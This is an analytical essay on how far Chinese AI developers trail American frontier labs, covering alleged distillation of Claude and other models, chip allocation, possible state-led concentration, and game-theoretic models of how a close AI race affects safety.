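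In the R1 paper, DeepSeek compared two ways of training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which has 32 billion parameters. The model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest when trained with reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6 per cent when trained to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent.

Distillation helps a follower more because the leader has no stronger model to copy. The leader can distil its own large models into ones that are cheaper to run, but it has to discover each new ability itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute, so a company with less compute has more to gain from reproducing them. Wildeford adds in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that the leader has to earn back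 billions in training costs, while a follower that avoided them can charge less.

A developer that only copied would always be behind, since it would have to wait for each new model to be released and then train its own model on the answers. But the wait can be short. Anthropic claims that MiniMax moved nearly half its collection effort to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A model trained this way can also outperform the original on some tasks if the developer then trains it further with reinforcement learning.

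### Who accuses whom

OpenAI said in early 2025 that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that Google has documented similar attempts against its Gemini models.

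Anthropic has published the most detail. It made its first accusations on 23 February 2026 and a much longer set on 10 September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). All the counts are Anthropic's own:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
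| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

These figures don't show how much each company learned. An exchange may be a single step in a long task, and some companies also used Claude to grade answers, clean up data or write research software. The counts can also change quickly. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The later figure is five times as high and covers a partly overlapping period. Either the traffic grew very fast in the summer, or Anthropic had missed much of it.

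In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used Claude to answer some requests without telling their customers, and had kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests at Moonshot in ten days. If this is true, some customers who were impressed by Kimi were really using Claude. It would not affect the government tests that ran the downloaded weights.

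Two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert saying that six Chinese companies had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu.

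The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's memo by late February, and Alibaba did not respond when the state-run newspaper Global Times asked about the June letter. The Chinese government rejected the September accusations and threatened to retaliate, according to Peng (2026), *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*. The fullest defence came from Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. In Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, he calls distillation a common industry technique and says Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge that these companies used fake accounts and broke Anthropic's terms.

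Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. It argues that distillation strengthens the case for them because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That argument is weak for simple imitation. If each of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges had 5,000 tokens, a model of K2's size could train on all of them in about 6,700 chip-days, or a week on 1,000 chips. Anthropic's data centres would already have generated the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American think tank CNAS, is more persuasive when it describes distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make up for a shortage of computing power.

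### How much does distillation explain?

Independent evidence supports the claim that distillation is widespread, but it shows much less about how far distillation has improved Chinese models. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), a study by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and elsewhere, tested models for signs that they had learned from other models. It found strong signs in most well-known models; the exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. The researchers had no reason to help Anthropic's case. But the models they tested are now old, and a model can also pick up another model's habits from web pages that quote the other model's answers.

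The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* examines Chinese research papers and finds a deliberate effort to capture the step-by-step reasoning of frontier models. Many of the researchers work for the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so their papers are better evidence of China's interest in distillation than of what DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

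The best-informed outsiders are cautious about how much distillation helps. Interconnects judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on V4, though it thought Moonshot and MiniMax had gained more. Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek is 80 times higher, but it covers July, three months after V4 came out. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers. Anthropic, however, says it found large gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

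Distillation probably explains more of the progress in coding and tool use, which the alleged campaigns targeted, than in the base models, which learn from trillions of tokens of other text. Tom's Hardware forecasts that without distillation the lag would be nine months instead of six to eight, which would make distillation worth roughly one to three months. That is a substantial part of the lag, but losing distillation would set Chinese developers back much further if they had little ability of their own.

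### Can American companies stop it?

Anthropic already had software to recognise distillation traffic when it made its first accusations in February. It has since strengthened that software and now asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. It also shares warning signs with other laboratories. In an analysis, Fudan University in Shanghai describes the effort as part of a coordinated push by companies, Congress and the White House. It reports that Bloomberg called the cooperation between American companies "rare".

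Anthropic has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude now gives only a summary of its reasoning, and Fable 5.1, released in September, limits what new customers can change in a conversation. These measures also hinder honest customers, who can no longer read the full reasoning to find out why an answer went wrong.

The defences seem to have some effect. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills after the safeguards spoiled the results, and a person familiar with Zhipu partly blamed such defences for the delay of GLM-5.5. But Anthropic also says Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One company's safeguards are therefore much less effective if a rival sells a similar model with weaker ones.

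Open-weight models are another substitute. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best of them are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer no longer needs Claude or GPT. American developers do this too. The start-up Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of post-training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But the best open-weight models are usually Chinese, so learning from them helps weaker Chinese developers catch up with stronger ones much more than it helps the strongest catch up with the Americans.

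The Interconnected essay predicts that losing American teacher models will be a "temporary setback" that hurts independent start-ups most, because larger companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos and the data from Xiaomi's devices. But such data is a poor substitute for worked examples of reasoning, and Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, one of the richest of these companies.

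## What would a real shift to the frontier involve?

A real shift to the frontier would take chips, money or researchers away from other work. Companies could move chips from serving customers to training models, or the state could favour one or two laboratories or merge several into a national project. By early December 2026 Beijing had tightened its control over AI researchers, but nothing public suggested that it had given any laboratory first claim on the country's chips.

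### How Chinese companies divide their chips now

Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave the clearest description of this division of compute in January 2026. He said American companies put a huge amount of compute into next-generation research, while his own team used "the vast majority" (ChinaTalk's translation) of its compute to deliver what it had promised. He gave no percentages, but if he meant about 80 per cent, Alibaba divided its chips in the same proportion as the application-focused firm in the earlier example, which used 8,000 for customers and 2,000 for research. OpenAI's split in 2025 was roughly even.

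Alibaba has a large cloud business, so a start-up may divide its chips differently. But across the industry, demand for chips has been shifting from training models to serving customers for some time. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, many of the companies that rushed to build large models in 2023 had stopped training new ones by 2024, while demand for inference was growing quickly. Graylin and colleagues observed that the World AI Conference in Shanghai had more than 100 models on display in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

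The two kinds of work have also been done in different places. Jacobs reports in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* that both companies sent training jobs to Nvidia clusters in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. DeepSeek trained inside China, on Nvidia chips it had collected before the bans.

The American rule of November 2026 therefore threatens research more than service to customers. Suppose the firm in the example uses its own 8,000 chips in China to serve customers and rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia for research. If it loses the rented chips, it has to move a quarter of its customer chips to research just to do as much research as before. Some companies may shift chips this way in 2027 without changing their strategy.

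However, not every chip that serves customers can be moved to training. Leading Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia hardware for the most intensive early stages of training, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, and RAND counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware by June 2025. Huawei chips that serve customers could more easily be used for part of reinforcement learning, because much of it is inference. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If that works, companies will find it much easier to move chips from serving customers to training.

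### Three forms a shift could take

**Companies move chips to training.** Without any order from Beijing, a company can limit new users, raise prices or cancel a product, and give the freed chips to its researchers. A firm that uses 80 per cent of its chips to serve customers can double the number for research by moving a quarter of those chips, while a firm with an even split would have to stop serving customers altogether to do the same. The internet groups therefore have the most room to shift, but they also have the most customers to lose.

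**The state favours one or two laboratories.** Beijing already has several ways to do this. Mint's *America’s chip restrictions are biting in China* reports that officials intervened in how SMIC's output is distributed and tried to give Huawei priority. Officials also control imports. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) reports that in January 2026 they told companies to buy Nvidia's H200 only when "necessary", without defining the word. They could therefore let a favoured laboratory buy more H200s without announcing a new policy.

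The state can also use funding to influence AI companies, but it has made limited use of it at DeepSeek. The national AI fund once planned to lead the company's first funding round but invested far less, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. It is unclear whether the fund or Liang Wenfeng wanted the smaller sum.

**The state creates a national project.** The project would put researchers, data and chips from several companies under one management. At a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, Xi Jinping told researchers and business leaders to make full use of China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, according to a New York Times report relayed by Jiang. But according to the same report, China's leaders put practical applications ahead of AGI, so he may not have meant an AGI project.

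### The AI 2027 scenario and what happened

The best-known scenario of a Chinese national AI project is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, China's leaders decide in mid-2026 that they are losing the AI race and begin to nationalise AI research. They build a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data centre and secure housing for researchers. The best staff gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, a fictional company representing China's leading laboratory.

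| | *AI 2027*, from mid-2026 | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the best American models | About six months | Probably six to eight months |
| Organisation | The best researchers merge into one collective | Several companies compete for staff, customers and investors |
| Existing compute | Almost half works for the collective | Companies control their own chips |
| New chips | More than 80 per cent go to the zone | Internet groups, start-ups and cloud companies compete for them |
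| Main site | One secure zone at a nuclear plant | Separate company data centres |

The scenario was roughly right about the lag but has so far been wrong about the government's response. The closest equivalent to the scenario's zone is DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia. Even if its 160,000 or more Huawei accelerators all arrived in one year, they would equal about 13 per cent of the processors that Huawei and Cambricon planned to make in 2026. DeepSeek is also funding the data centre with investors' money.

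Competition for chips looks more like a market than a national project. The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all approached Huawei about new orders after DeepSeek released V4 in April. DeepSeek said its service would remain constrained until Huawei increased production.

*AI 2027* did not predict that concentration alone would close the gap. In its scenario, Chinese spies steal the weights of a leading American model in early 2027.

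### What would concentration buy?

One way to value extra compute is to ask how long the leading developers would take to gain the same amount. Suppose the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. A Chinese laboratory that multiplies its own compute by *m* then moves forward by:

months gained = 12 × ln(*m*) ÷ ln(5)

For a doubling, the formula gives 12 × 0.69 ÷ 1.61, or about 5 months. But developers also learn to get more from the same chips. If efficiency also triples each year, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so 15 replaces 5 in the formula and a doubling is worth only about 3 months. The 3-month figure is the better guide to the lag because American models improve through both added compute and greater efficiency. The two growth rates are assumptions, close to Epoch AI's estimates for recent years.

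| Change in a laboratory's research compute | Increase | Months, compute only | Months, with efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company raises its research share from 20 to 40 per cent | 2 times | 5 | 3 |
| A company raises its research share from 20 to 80 per cent | 4 times | 10 | 6 |
| The state gives one of five equal laboratories the chips of all five | 5 times | 12 | 7 |
| A national project has ten times the compute of today's best laboratory | 10 times | 17 | 10 |

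On paper, a tenfold increase would more than cover the present lag. This assumes that the extra chips are as good as the old ones and can work together, and that the laboratory has enough data and skilled staff to use them. It also assumes that the increase covers experiments as well as final training runs, and that American developers carry on as before. Chips scattered across the country could not work together in this way. A merger also takes time, and if moving staff and rewriting software stopped work for three months, the delay would cancel the gain from doubling compute.

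The gain from a merger also comes only once. To keep its position afterward, the project must add new chips as fast as its rivals do. If its compute grows threefold a year while the American leaders' grows fivefold, the advantage from doubling its compute would be gone in 16 months. The advantage from a tenfold increase would last about four and a half years.

China's total supply of computing power sets another limit. Lin thought American compute might be 10 to 100 times greater. If five American companies split theirs equally, a project using every AI chip in China would have half as much compute as one of those companies at a ratio of 10, and a twentieth as much at a ratio of 100. By the same formula, with efficiency included, the project would be about 3 months behind in the first case and 13 months behind in the second. China would also have no chips left to serve customers.

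These figures probably understate how hard it would be to close the last few months of the gap. By this method, a Chinese laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute should be ten months behind. The actual lag is shorter, partly because following is easier than leading, and a laboratory that caught up would lose that advantage.

### What would a shift cost?

Customers would notice the shift first, and a company that turned them away would struggle to win them back because cheap alternatives are easy to find. OhmyNews reports that Tencent is selling its new Hy4 model at half price until the end of the year, and that DeepSeek charges even less. Alibaba has more at stake than model fees, because it sells its newest model in a monthly subscription that works across its coding tools, office software and cloud services. DeepSeek relies more on investors' money than on sales, so losing customers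 would hurt it less.

How much a shift to the frontier would harm AI Plus depends on which chips are diverted. A temporary shortage of training chips would do little harm. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that few application developers train their own models, and that those who do don't need very powerful chips. But the programme's adoption target for 2027 includes AI agents, which use a lot of inference. Diverting many of the chips that serve customers would make that target even harder to reach, as would closing the open-weight models that many local applications use.

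State programmes have also wasted a lot of hardware. China added at least 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough in theory for several clusters of 100,000, yet many data centres stood idle. Companies and local governments had bought chips without the skills to run them, or installed them where demand was low, and the Chinese press wrote about "fake" 10,000-chip clusters. Beijing responded by allowing new data centres only in eight designated hubs. Chip factories have failed too. HSMC, in Wuhan, planned to invest 128 billion yuan but closed in 2021 without starting commercial production.

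Waste would reduce the benefit of concentration less than proportionately. If half of a tenfold increase in compute sat idle, the laboratory would gain about seven months instead of ten, on the calculation that includes efficiency. Choosing the wrong laboratory could be a more serious mistake. In the year to November 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot each had a claim to China's best model at some point. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said that Chinese models keep overtaking one another, and claimed only that his own GLM-4.5 was first on the day of its release. An official who had picked one champion in 2023 could easily have left the others short of resources.

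A national project would also break with how China usually builds an industry. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, Wang reports that roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in two years. Wang thinks this is more likely the result of industrial policy than of the bubble some investors see, as in solar panels and electric cars, where the state also funded many new companies. That method wastes money, but it doesn't require officials to know the winner in advance. Merging the laboratories would avoid some duplicated research, but less than in the United States, because Chinese developers already publish many of their methods.

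### Are companies already pushing as hard as they can?

Some people would say no shift is needed, because Chinese companies are already going as fast as their chips allow. Semafor reports that DeepSeek wants to at least double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI (*Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*). In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI, but not superintelligence, seriously as a goal.

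Companies' efforts to get chips are better evidence of a shift to the frontier than their statements about AGI. Hindustan Times reports that China has several large clusters of smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the November rule, companies have also been looking for ways to use data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. Industry insiders call such arrangements risky. A company satisfied with adapting existing models would have little reason to take these risks.

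The argument is strongest for DeepSeek, whose founder treats sales as a fallback, and weaker for internet groups such as Alibaba. DeepSeek has moved idle chips to research at night, whereas Alibaba offers its subscribers a discount between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Alibaba is selling computing time that its researchers might have used, though it may have good technical reasons, since the chips that serve its customers may be poor at training.

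Spending plans are also shrinking. Tencent will probably spend less in 2027 than in 2026, and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has said the company may cut its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and related services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, but they cannot meet the demand. The cuts therefore reflect a chip shortage more than a loss of interest in the frontier.

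The argument doesn't hold for the state, which would have let in H200 chips if frontier AI were its priority. Each Chinese company that Washington cleared to buy H200s could buy up to 75,000, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. That is far more than the large internet companies had received by November. With 75,000, one company could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V4 in about six days.

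China's government and its AI companies do not share a single strategy. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an American bet on frontier capability and a Chinese bet on wide adoption, which is a fair summary of Beijing's policy. But Qian's *China's AI Landscape* examined more than 6,000 records of AI models and services filed with regulators and found that private companies drive development, and that the leading ones are building specialised models instead of all following the same path. A shift by the state would therefore change more than a shift by the start-ups, because several of them have already made the frontier their main aim.

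### Which signs have appeared?

| Sign | What would point to a shift | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip allocation | Orders that give one or two laboratories first claim on chips | Priority for Huawei, but no known order for a laboratory |
| Closed weights | Several laboratories stop publishing weights at about the same time | Officials have discussed limits, but most leading companies still publish |
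| Secrecy | Laboratories stop publishing methods and code | No general retreat |
| Travel limits | Researchers need permission to go abroad | Yes |
| Officials' targets | Promotion depends on advances in model capability | None known |

Travel limits are the clearest sign so far. In May, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). The government selects these staff by their importance to the country as well as by rank, and it has long treated nuclear scientists similarly. It later extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Since 15 September, the authorities have also been able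 to stop people from leaving if they judge them a danger to "industrial or technological security", as The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

These limits show that Beijing values the researchers, but it would want to keep their knowledge in the country under almost any strategy. Officials became more worried about leaks after Meta bought Manus, an AI firm that had moved from China to Singapore. Beijing made Meta undo the purchase. The limits could even slow frontier research if they lead ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers.

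The evidence on closed weights is mixed. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the talks on limiting foreign access that became public in July involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. But laboratory leaders told Graylin they felt no pressure. He thinks they may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than a general ban.

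Companies have since made different choices about whether to publish their models' weights. In August Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for its largest models, but three months later it offered Qwen4-Max only by subscription. Tencent published a preview of Hy4 in August and has promised the weights of the final version. If Beijing had ordered companies to keep the weights of their best models private, their choices would probably not have differed in this way.

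There is little sign of secrecy either. On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, along with two hours of data from its live service. But the release helps Huawei sell chips, which Beijing also wants, so it does not rule out more secrecy about training methods. Nor can public releases rule out a secret laboratory.

Officials still have little reason to put frontier AI first. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on job creation, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A large training run counts towards innovation but creates few local jobs, while a factory that adopts AI can help with several of these criteria.

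Chip allocation would be the strongest sign of a shift, because giving one laboratory more chips leaves fewer for everyone else. Companies may move chips to research in 2027 simply to replace what they lose abroad, so a change in how they divide their chips would be weak evidence about their strategy. It would be better evidence if Beijing released large numbers of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong to one or two laboratories, because that would mean putting frontier AI ahead of China's own chipmakers.

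## How would a Chinese frontier push change the race?

A Chinese developer close behind the American leaders could lead both sides to spend less time on safety. In formal models of races, this happens only under certain conditions, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Two practical effects are easier to predict. Defenders would have less time to prepare before dangerous abilities appeared in models that anyone can download, and American politicians would have another argument for export controls and against safety rules.

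### How racing can weaken safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

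A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader that has chosen safety *s*, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It compares two results:

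- If it overtakes, its own AI works with probability *s* − Δ, which is worth *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*).

Overtaking is better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ ÷ *e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the gap is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety.

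Take an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the second team could win with just under 0.8. That would be worth almost 0.8 to it, compared with 0.45 for letting the leader win. The leader has to cut its own safety to 0.2 before the second team gains nothing by overtaking, and the chance of disaster is then 80 per cent. The table gives the chance of disaster for other values:

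| Gap between first and second | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 40 per cent |

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can convert a lag of six to eight months into a gap on this scale.

### When a closer rival doesn't raise the risk

A rival can catch up somewhat without changing the leader's choice, as long as the gap stays larger than the enmity. The gap that matters is between first and second place, and in 2026 the best Chinese models usually ranked behind those of at least two American companies. A Chinese developer could therefore gain several months on the leader without affecting that choice.

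This is less reassuring if Chinese developers fear an American victory more than American companies fear one another's. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their formula can be extended to let it vary. Each rival then limits the leader's safety level to Δ ÷ *e*, and the lowest limit applies. An American rival with a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2 would limit the leader to a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese rival with a gap of 0.4 and an enmity of 1 would limit it to 0.4, and so would determine the leader's choice despite being four times as far behind. If the Chinese rival then halved its gap, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 80 per cent.

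Safety also depends on what the teams know. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows either capability. It averages 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that can see a small gap react to it. A secret Chinese push might therefore be safer than an open one, though this result depends heavily on the model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

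A closer rival can reduce the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race in which each side can deploy a technology early or wait until it understands it better. In its model, if the two sides are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower cuts corners because that is its best chance of winning, and the shared risk falls once it catches up. If hostility is moderate or the follower is much weaker, it cuts corners only if it draws level. China in late 2026 looks more like the fairly capable follower, so the effect of its catching up depends mainly on how hostile the two sides are.

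*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The model allows a catastrophe, such as a real loss of control, to be worse than losing the race, as most people would think it is. A simplified version shows why equal rivals are the most tempted to race. If both pause, each has an even chance of a victory worth 1, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races alone, it is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 minus 15 per cent of the harm a catastrophe would do. Racing is therefore the better choice unless that harm is more than about 2.3 times the value of victory. A state so far ahead that it would win even while pausing has no reason to race, though its rival may race in the hope of overtaking it. Two of the seven authors work with the Future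 of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

Evidence from real people is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a game in which 338 people played in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers expected players to be more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. The opponent's behaviour mattered more. After one player made an unsafe move, the odds of an unsafe reply were 80 to 90 per cent higher. Players who were behind also took more risks, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers looked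 for both patterns after their planned tests had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

### Is there a race at all?

In these models, both sides are racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called the American story of a race with China "the most dangerous fiction" in a 2025 paper. He argued that neither China's public statements nor its known spending showed a state racing towards AGI. But if Washington acts as though China is racing, Beijing may decide that holding back is too risky, and its response will then seem to prove Washington right. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that a leader in AI could one day turn its advantage into a lasting global one.

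American technology companies have promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, for example, used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. The companies' interest in the story doesn't make it false. The article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with the article's author and Transformer's editor, so it isn't independent support for his view. He has also warned about race rhetoric since at least 2018, so he has a long-held position to defend.

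Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attack the case for racing more directly. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better for each country whatever the other does, and then change the payoffs in two steps. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers:

| Payoff to one country | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The usual case for racing | Hold back 3, race 4 | Hold back 0, race 2 |
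| After counting the dangers of a race | Hold back 3, race 4 | Hold back 0, race 1 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | Hold back 3, race 3 | Hold back 0, race 1 |

The dangers in the second row include preventive war, misuse and loss of control. The doubt in the third row comes from the many ways a rival can limit a lead, such as stealing the model, distilling it or sabotaging a data centre. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence gave its owner decisive military power, a race towards it would give the other side a strong reason to start a war.

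In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument against racing therefore also depends on their claims that cooperation has benefits of its own and that restraint makes the rival less likely to race. Those claims are reasonable but much harder to test. Neither author has an obvious commercial interest, though Dung also worked on Roussel's paper in favour of a moratorium.

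A 2025 paper gave three signs that no race to AGI was under way: governments invested little in frontier models, researchers moved freely between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. The point about investment still mostly holds for China, which has no known state budget for a frontier model and is holding up hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips in Hong Kong. The other two signs are weaker now that Beijing requires leading AI staff to get permission to travel and Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed.

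Ó hÉigeartaigh's description still roughly fits the Chinese state, but it fits the companies less well. DeepSeek has raised about $23 billion, and Zhipu has set aside about $3 billion for self-improving AI. The evidence that American policy caused this is mixed. Export controls gave Chinese firms a reason to switch to domestic chips, but Beijing's campaign for self-reliance began years earlier.

### Would a longer American lead help?

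Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion from the dangers of a close race. Its *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios. In the better one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead because it has tightened controls on chips and stopped distillation. Democracies then have time to set rules for AI, and China has a reason to cooperate. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China spreads them through its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals do. Anthropic argues that companies in such a race would release models with less testing, and that governments would be afraid to regulate them.

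Anthropic has a clear interest in this argument. In its preferred scenario, Chinese companies lose almost all their customers outside a few autocracies, and American developers such as Anthropic would gain many of those customers.

The lead may also be harder to get than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, so the gap in chips is growing. But Tom's Hardware forecast a lag of only nine months without distillation, and the earlier calculation for Moonshot without its chips abroad gave ten months. Losing both could make the lag longer.

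A longer lead also doesn't guarantee more safety. In Armstrong's formula, the leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity. If controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.33. China's protest against the November 2026 chip rule suggests enmity may well rise. American companies are racing one another too, so they might not use a lead over China to slow down.

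In April 2026, when Chinese models were probably six to eight months behind, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Competition did not prevent caution in that case. But a company might act differently with a rival two months behind, and Anthropic may not be typical, since it presents itself as unusually careful.

### What Washington does with the argument

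Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government that wants to win a race has two priorities: avoid slowing down its own developers and try to slow down its rival's. American policy towards China has followed both.

Slowing China has wide support in Congress. The House of Representatives passed its bill on remote access to chips by 369 to 22, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. Rules for American companies have been more divisive. In 2025 the House voted to ban state AI regulation for ten years, but Congress then dropped the ban. Its supporters had warned that America would lose to China without it, and Senator Ted Cruz made a similar argument for light regulation at the time. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes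 him saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a greater than 10 per cent risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. So far, fear of China hasn't ruled out every precaution. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. But the accord is voluntary, so it doesn't require anyone to accept a disadvantage.

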